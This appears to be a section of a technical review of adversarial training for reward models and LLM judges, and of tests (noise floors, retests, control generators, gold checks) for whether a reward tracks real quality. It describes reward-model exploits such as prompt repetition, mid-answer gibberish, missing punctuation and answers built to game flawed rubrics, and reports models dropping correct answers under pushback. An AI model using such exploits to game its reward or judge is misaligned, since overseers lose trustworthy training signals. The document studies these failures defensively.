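### Finding failures by rewarding disagreement

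*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the reward models that score language models' answers. Its method, Adv-RM, rewards a generator for answers on which two reward models disagree, then uses those answers to retrain the reward model under attack.

Let R₁ be the score from the target model and R₂ the score from a second model, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rewarding the plain difference between them could produce an answer that both models like, one of them more than the other. Bukharin and colleagues therefore used

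R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T

T is the target model's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer that the target scores below T gets a much higher reward. The experiments used λ values of 8, 10 and 12, so most of the reward comes from the target's dislike. With λ = 10 and T = 0, an answer that scores 3 from the first model and 0 from the target earns 3. An answer that scores 0.5 and −1 earns 10.5, even though the gap between its scores is half as large.

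A filter then keeps the answers that pass the threshold and whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. One test used a larger reward model as the gold check and a strict definition of success, in which the target had to score the answer above average and the gold model had to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. By this definition, 93% of the attacks on training prompts succeeded with the filter and 73% without it. Giving the two models equal weight reduced the success rate to 16%, so plain disagreement was a poor way to find bad answers. Removing the threshold reduced the rate to zero.

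Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the target preferred the adversarial answer but the evaluator preferred the other one.

| Target | Example of a weakness | Success, human evaluators | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
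| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The reported success rate of over 80% slightly overstates the result for the last model. Human evaluators found that ordinary over-optimisation against the same targets succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one target to another. This suggests that the weaknesses were quirks of individual models, but the reward also favoured answers that a second model rated poorly, which selects against attacks that transfer.

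Disagreement predicted quality only among the adversarial answers. Its correlation with the gold score there was −0.70, which accounts for about half of the variation in quality, compared with −0.05 among ordinary answers. Part of this difference probably comes from the design, because the second reward model was trained on the gold model's preferences and the generator was searching for answers that the second model scored low.

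These correlations count against the sceptics' practice of subtracting disagreement from every reward, since doing so mostly adds noise on ordinary answers. They also give little support to the idea that disagreement marks something valuable to learn, because the most disputed answers were mostly bad.

### What the retraining achieved

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer that the model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better without having a person check. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar.

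Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the test with a gold reward model, their best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Bukharin and colleagues used reward models of 8 billion parameters, so they haven't shown that retraining would repair the three leading models in the table.

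The two-round result is weaker than it sounds, because the attack that failed was the one that had supplied the training data. Similarly, the Go program beat every attacker it had trained against. Adv-RM also can't find a bad answer that both reward models score highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The delay in reward hacking is better evidence of a repair, because ordinary training against a reward model is a different kind of attack.

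Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that the Adv-RM experiments did not include standard attacks. They ran these attacks on reward models they had retrained themselves with a mixture of methods. Each attack took an answer that the model had correctly ranked below another and edited it for up to 512 steps, trying to make it score higher than the other.

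| Attack | Used in retraining? | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | Yes | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Yes | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | No | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |

Retraining helped most against the attacks it had included. The unfamiliar attack still nearly always succeeded, but it needed about 70% more edits on average, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues warn against reading the high success rates as a failure of retraining, since they deliberately gave the attacks a large budget. On that view, retraining made the weaknesses harder to exploit but did not remove them.

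Retraining lowered the reward models' average accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues also trained language models against both kinds of reward model. An AI evaluator chose the answers from language models trained against the retrained reward models slightly more often. In one typical comparison, it chose them 46% of the time and the other answers 43% of the time, and the rest were ties.

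### Where the new labels come from

Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if the second model gives it a very low score. Systems that keep updating the judge need new labels throughout training, and if those labels come from the judge itself, retraining may only reinforce its mistakes.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to get round this by ranking answers according to how a model produced them. Their system adds a trainable judge to the challenger and solver of R-Zero. The challenger earns more for tasks on which the judge gives the solver low scores, and the solver earns more for high scores. The judge then trains on two kinds of pair:

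- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from subtasks ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt. For a family trip to Paris, the subtasks might be transport, hotels and daily activities.

Afterwards, Chu and colleagues checked these labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, to choose the better answer. It agreed with 88% of the solver-over-challenger labels at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became hard for both models. Its agreement with the labels for assembled answers was only 21% in the first round, passed 50% in the fourth and later reached 70% to 80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55% of its first-round labels matched Claude's choices, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

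The judge's accuracy on a separate benchmark for reward models still rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. The gain was largest, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs in which the better answer was written more plainly than the worse one. That is encouraging, because generators tend to exploit a judge's preference for polished writing.

Retraining the judge also helped the solver. With a frozen judge, the solver's progress matched the full system's for three rounds and then stalled. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Other language models scored the open-ended tasks, so some of the 4.4-point difference could reflect preferences those models share with the trained judge. The final judge's benchmark scores show that it became more accurate on existing answers, but Chu and colleagues did not train an attacker against it, so it is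 unclear whether it also became harder to fool.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get their labels from an external validator. A critic model reads the generator's output and names one thing that is likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. The validator then checks only that claim, by consulting Wikipedia or running a test. The critic gets the reward if it finds a real error, and the generator gets it otherwise. On eight-sentence biographies, the method reached a factual accuracy of 88.9% with about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with about 439,000.

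Wu and colleagues also tested what happens without each part of the system, using a smaller model:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, reliable validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic, reliable validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

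The generator appears slightly more accurate when trained with the frozen critic, but it achieved this by stating fewer facts. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to avoid them, while a trained critic stayed above 39%. Random labels left the generator worse than no training. Updating the critic therefore helped only when it had a reliable signal of which of its claims were right. Even then, the generator receives no penalty for errors the critic does not mention.

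Correct labels may not be enough if the judge can learn a shortcut. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a generator to imitate the written reasoning of a family of language models, and a critic to tell the imitations from the originals. As in a GAN, the labels were known to be correct. But when the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on pairs held back from training, yet gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the generator.

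Wang's report gives no figures for the smaller critic and also promotes a data service, so this is more a useful warning than a rule. In one J-Zero experiment, a judge with 3 billion parameters, fewer than the solver's 4 billion, worked almost as well as a judge with 8 billion.

The larger critic may have had a bias of its own. An independent model gave real reasoning an average authenticity score of 0.66 and the generator's imitations 0.68. The imitations that the critic picked as the best of four scored 0.82. Since that is well above the score for real reasoning, the critic was probably selecting exaggerated versions of the family's style.

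### Telling repair from a cycle

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. Designers add pairs in which the long answer is worse, and the retrained reward model starts to prefer short ones. The generator then learns to write answers that are too short. If the next round of training uses only the newest failures, the preference for length may return, and the two models will cycle like the one-number GAN. If the old pairs stay in the data, neither "longer is better" nor "shorter is better" fits all of it, so the reward model has to learn a better rule.

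Retraining should converge when the new labels are right, old failures stay in the training data, the failures are varied enough to rule out shortcuts, and the judge can learn the real distinction. It is likely to cycle when the judge forgets. Adv-RM reduces this risk by training each reward model from scratch on all the pairs collected so far. J-Zero's judge is more likely to forget because it trains only on pairs from the latest challenger and solver, though its steady benchmark scores suggest that it did not forget much.

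Two measurements can distinguish the possible outcomes. One is to save every version of the generator and the judge and test each against all the others, as Tseng and colleagues did. The other is to train an attacker from scratch against each version of the judge and record how much computation it needs to reach a set success rate, using a gold check to confirm the successes.

| Outcome | Old attacks on the newest judge | Cost of a new attack |
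|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Some work again | Stays about the same |
| Weaknesses move | Still fail | Stays about the same |
| Repair | Still fail | Rises with each round |

If a new attacker needs 100 GPU-hours to exploit the first judge, 110 for the second and 105 for the third, retraining has only replaced old weaknesses with new ones. If it needs 100, 400 and 1,600, the judge is becoming harder to exploit, even if it is never perfect. The attackers should use a method that played no part in the retraining. Designers should run several attackers, because one that gets stuck will make the judge look safer than it is.

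The Go program did not return to its old weaknesses, since its later versions still beat the old attackers. Its weaknesses mostly moved from one kind of ring of stones to another, though there was some sign of repair when it searched deeply. The Adv-RM attack failed after two rounds, which could mean either that retraining repaired the weaknesses or that it replaced them with ones this attack can't find.

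## How to test whether a reward is tracking quirks

If a judge changes its answers at random, a reward for changed answers will sometimes be high even when the generator has learned nothing. The first test should therefore measure the noise floor, which is how often the judge's answer changes when its input stays the same. Later tests check for errors that repeat every time and for gains the reward did not cause.

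### Measuring the noise floor

To measure how much the judge's output varies by chance, designers can run the judge several times on identical input, with the same settings as in training. If the reward depends on an argument changing the judge's answer, they should run the judge with a neutral text of similar length in place of the argument.

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. Rerunning the judge changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku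 4.5 to 9.7%, so one judge's flip rate is a poor guide to another's.

Noise also varies between items. In Yorke's runs, 43.4% of outcomes changed when the judge had rated the two answers equal, but only about 5% changed when it had a strong preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare closely matched answers 50 times each at a higher temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question, but on one question 56% did. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat result 95% of the time. Ayyagari's recommended minimum of five reruns may be enough to estimate a judge's overall noise, but not to settle a close item.

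Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, measured how often the outcome of a longer process changes when it is repeated. Language models wrote marking schemes for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. An attacker wrote an answer designed to score well, a judge compared its score with that of an honest answer, and a verifier decided whether the attacker had made unsupported claims. When they repeated the process with the same marking schemes, 3 of 22 outcomes (13.6%) changed. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 5% to 33%.

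Rerunning a judge can't reveal an error that it makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two that were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the order of the answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured the same position about 69% of the time. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, the evidence included no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, and the marking scheme gave full credit for putting the probability at 0.0%. The attacker's answer scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36. Rerunning the judge would probably give much the same scores, because the fault is in the marking scheme.

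### Retesting the winners

A small amount of noise can produce a large apparent effect when a generator keeps only its best attempts. Suppose a judge changes its answer at random 10% of the time, and the generator makes 20 attempts on each item and keeps any that causes a flip. It will show a flip on

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of the items. If the designers run the judge again on the winning attempts, only about 10% will flip.

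They should compare that result with the repeat noise on the same items, because the average across all items can mislead. Suppose the 10% average comes from a quarter of the items, on which the judge flips 40% of the time, while it never flips on the rest. The generator will find flips on nearly all of that quarter, and 40% of them will flip again in a retest. This is four times the average noise, but the judge would flip just as often on those items without the generator.

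Rewards for inconsistent answers have the same problem. Suppose a solver gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Its ten attempts will split five to five about 2.6% of the time, and an even split earns the maximum reward under R-Zero's formula. With 20 such questions, there is a 41% chance that at least one will split evenly. Scoring the selected questions again with ten new attempts would expose most of these chance splits.

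Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied the same effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. In a simplified form of their model, the candidates' true quality has standard deviation s and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. The best of K candidates then appears to beat the average candidate by

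κ √(s² + e²)

where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. As with noisy reward-model scores, only a share of that lead is real, here s²/(s² + e²). If s is 2 points and e is 6, the best of four appears to lead by 6.5 points, but its expected true lead is about 0.65.

In the main experiment, systems that repeatedly used the same 16 test questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to detect a gain of two or three points. The new questions also have to stay out of the selection process, or scores on them will gradually become biased in the same way.

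A retest on fresh samples catches lucky winners. It misses a trick that works on the judge every time.

### Changing the wording or the judge

Some repeatable quirks depend on how the designers word the judge's instructions, the order in which they present the answers, or which model they use. Changing one of these at a time can expose them, as long as the designers subtract the ordinary noise. Yorke calculates

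excess = share of outcomes that change − average repeat noise of the two set-ups

Switching to instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes. But simply repeating the test changed 21.2% with the original instructions and 19.3% with the new ones, so the switch added only 6.7 percentage points beyond this repeat noise. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points above repeat noise, although this set-up also dropped several other instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) also compared the effect of rewording with each judge's own repeat agreement. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

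*ImpossibleRubrics* tested three Claude models as the judge, keeping the marking schemes, answers and verifier's decisions fixed. Changing the judge changed which answer scored higher in 4 of 60 cases, but didn't change any final outcomes. However, the verifier had found unsupported claims in only 10 of the 60 attacks, so changing the judge could have altered few outcomes.

Changing the verifier mattered far more. Qin and colleagues gave the same 45 attacks to three models:

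| Verifier | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |

All three agreed on the 15 attacks that Claude flagged, but they worked from the same written list of permitted and prohibited claims, so a mistake in that list could mislead them all. Transfer tests usually have this limitation.

### Sorting flips by direction

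A changed answer can correct a mistake or create one, so the total number of changes is a poor measure of whether the generator is useful. For problems with known answers, designers should count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 math and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" without giving any new information.

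| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its correct answers when told it was wrong, and GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% when asked if it was sure. A generator rewarded for flips could get a high reward from either model by learning one short sentence. The study didn't have the models answer again without a challenge, so random variation may account for some of the changes, but probably not for most of the largest ones.

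Rates are more informative than counts, because a judge that starts with more right answers has more of them to lose. After "You are wrong!", Gemini 3 Pro gave up 8% of its right answers and corrected 35% of its wrong ones, so it was much more likely to change an answer that needed changing. The counts alone, 14 right answers lost and 11 gained, look like a slight harm. Chance can also produce corrections, since a random switch away from a wrong answer on a four-option question will be right a third of the time.

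Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, built direction into a reward. They trained the model that receives the criticism, not the one that writes it. After a standard critical, neutral or supportive comment, the model answers a multiple-choice science question again and earns

- 1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one
- 0.6 for keeping a right answer
- −0.1 for remaining wrong
- −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

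Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. When the larger model was rewarded only for a correct final answer, 3.89% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 3.72% from right to wrong, so the two almost cancelled out. With a reward for the direction of the change, these figures were 7.54% and 3.33%. The complete system reached 13.54% and 4.58%, partly because a separate model chose the final answer. It made more harmful changes than the untrained model (2.68%), but also far more helpful ones.

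Correcting a mistake earns more reward than being right from the start, so a model could gain more reward by giving a wrong answer first. Xu and colleagues direct most of the training at the second answer, which should limit this. The smaller model's first answers became slightly less accurate on all three benchmarks, but the larger model's did not, so there is little sign that either model learned to exploit the reward.

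Designers could use similar weights to reward a generator for helpful flips and penalise it for harmful ones. Separating the two catches persuasion that makes a judge less accurate. But this only works where someone knows the right answer, and it doesn't show whether a correction came from a sound argument or from luck.

### Checking a random sample

A gold check on a random sample of the rewarded outputs estimates what share of them reflect something real. The sample has to be random because picking the most impressive or most suspicious outputs would make the estimate too high or too low.

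To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of outputs to check is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate takes the most outputs when the true rate is 50%. At 95% confidence, that requires 385 outputs for a margin of 5 percentage points and 97 for a margin of 10. Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. For example, Claude's 15 successes in 45 runs give a 95% interval of 21% to 48%. For rare failures, if n random outputs contain none, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. Ruling out a 1% failure rate therefore takes about 300 outputs with no failures.

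Designers should also check outputs that earned little reward. If 60% of the questions are valid in both the high-reward and low-reward groups, the reward isn't selecting for validity. Checking about 385 outputs from each group gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are 60% and 50%.

The test should compare outputs that are scored against each other during training. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. When the judge chose the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27. Training methods that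 score each output against the average for its prompt depend on this lower figure.

Another language model is a poor substitute for the gold check on disputed items, which are the items a reward for disagreement selects. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six models decide whether web pages were relevant to claims and supported them, then had a person review all 1,248 decisions. On the 378 decisions where the models disagreed, individual models matched the person's label 38% to 85% of the time for relevance and 43% to 67% of the time for factual support.

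The results should separate wrong outputs that the judge accepts from right ones that it rejects. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges, which rated between 43% and 72% of the pages relevant. The human-reviewed figure was 79%, so all eight were too strict.

The gold check catches mistakes that every judge shares, as long as the reviewers don't share them. Repeating it during training shows whether the judge's correlation with the truth is falling. An exposure audit beforehand can suggest which flaws to look for. But finding that most outputs are valid doesn't show that the instability reward made them valid.

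### Comparing with a control generator

Training on any reasonable set of questions may improve a solver, so designers need a second generator for comparison that isn't rewarded for instability. It should start from the same weights and have the same prompts, filters, number of outputs and amount of training. Designers then train identical solvers on correctly labelled questions from each generator and test them on new problems. If the solvers improve equally, the instability reward had no measurable benefit.

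A good control is to shuffle the rewards among the outputs in each batch. The generator receives the same set of reward values, but they no longer depend on what it wrote. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tried this with a generator that writes programs as training data for a small model. Shuffling the rewards made the trained model much worse, and reversing their sign made it worse than a model with random weights. The model trained with the real reward also did better than one trained on programs made of random symbols. These results are strong evidence that the reward selected useful programs, at least for a model of that size.

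Another control is to train the solver on a fixed set of questions. *CasePlay* (2026), which trains a model on medical case reports, used about 19,000 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote from the same reports. Self-play did better than the fixed set with the same number of solver updates. But the fixed questions came from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

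Designers can also put an untrained copy of the solver through the same evaluation, as *Phantom Gains* (2026) does. Any improvement the copy appears to make must come from noise or from how they calculate the result. They should repeat this measurement, because the baseline is itself an estimate.

A control generator identifies gains that would have happened anyway. It can miss a quirk that both generators exploit, so the final comparison needs problems with known answers.

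### Retraining the judge

If a judge is uncertain about the generator's items because it has something left to learn, training on them should reduce that uncertainty and improve its accuracy elsewhere. Designers can label a set of the items correctly, train the judge on part of the set, and measure its uncertainty on the rest. They should also test its accuracy on problems that neither model produced. To see how much of the improvement would come from any extra training, they can train a second copy of the judge on the same number of randomly chosen items.

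| Uncertainty on unseen items | Accuracy on separate problems | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises more than with random items | The items exposed a real gap |
| Falls | Doesn't change | The judge learned a convention or a skill of little wider use |
| Falls | Falls | The labels were wrong, or the items taught a harmful habit |
| Stays high | Doesn't change | The outcome is random or ambiguous, or the judge needs more data or capacity |

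Both measurements are necessary because a judge can become consistent without becoming more accurate, as with the ambiguous triangle question.

The separate problems should also differ in format from the training items. In an early experiment in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model appeared to improve over three generations of training on its own questions. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers asked for answers in a neutral way, because the model had adapted to the original test format. In a later experiment, the combined results met the target at every step, but they did not show that any one model had improved repeatedly, because each step's gain came from a single run. Designers should follow each run separately.

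This test detects uncertainty that training can't usefully remove. It may wrongly reject a valuable item that needs more examples than the designers supplied, and it does little to detect mistakes the judge makes confidently.

### When no gold check exists

Designers can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, and a scientific hypothesis by collecting new data. If neither is possible, they can build cases so that they know the correct answer. For example, they might remove the decisive evidence from a set of documents, so that the correct answer is that the question can't be settled. These cases test how the judge handles known faults, which may differ from the faults a generator will find.

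Consistency tests can also prove that a judge is wrong without revealing the right answer. Suppose swapping the order of two answers reverses the judge's preference on 30% of pairs. At least one verdict on each of those pairs must be wrong, so the judge's average error rate over both orders is at least 15%. The true rate could be far higher, because a judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders passes this test.

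Having a judge commit to its own answer first can help if the judge can solve the problem. Otherwise, designers can use judges from different companies and report the range of results instead of an average. That range can be wide, as it was for the three verifiers in *ImpossibleRubrics*.

This evidence can show that a reward is tracking quirks, but it can't confirm that the reward is tracking something real, because every judge may share the same mistake. In that situation, it's safer to use instability to choose items for human review than to train a generator on it.

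| Test | Error it catches | Error it misses | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the judge on the same input | Random changes mistaken for an effect | Errors the judge makes every time | No |
| Retest the winners on fresh samples | Lucky results that selection picked out | Tricks that work every time | No |
| Change the wording, order or judge | Quirks of one prompt or model | Mistakes that all the judges share | No |
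| Sort flips by direction | Persuasion that makes the judge less accurate | Corrections that happen by luck | Yes |
| Gold check on a random sample | Invalid outputs, including those that every judge accepts | Gains that the reward didn't cause | Yes |
| Matched control generator | Gains from practice, format or extra data | Quirks that both generators exploit | Yes |
| Retrain the judge | Uncertainty that training can't usefully remove | Confident mistakes, and skills that need more examples | Yes |
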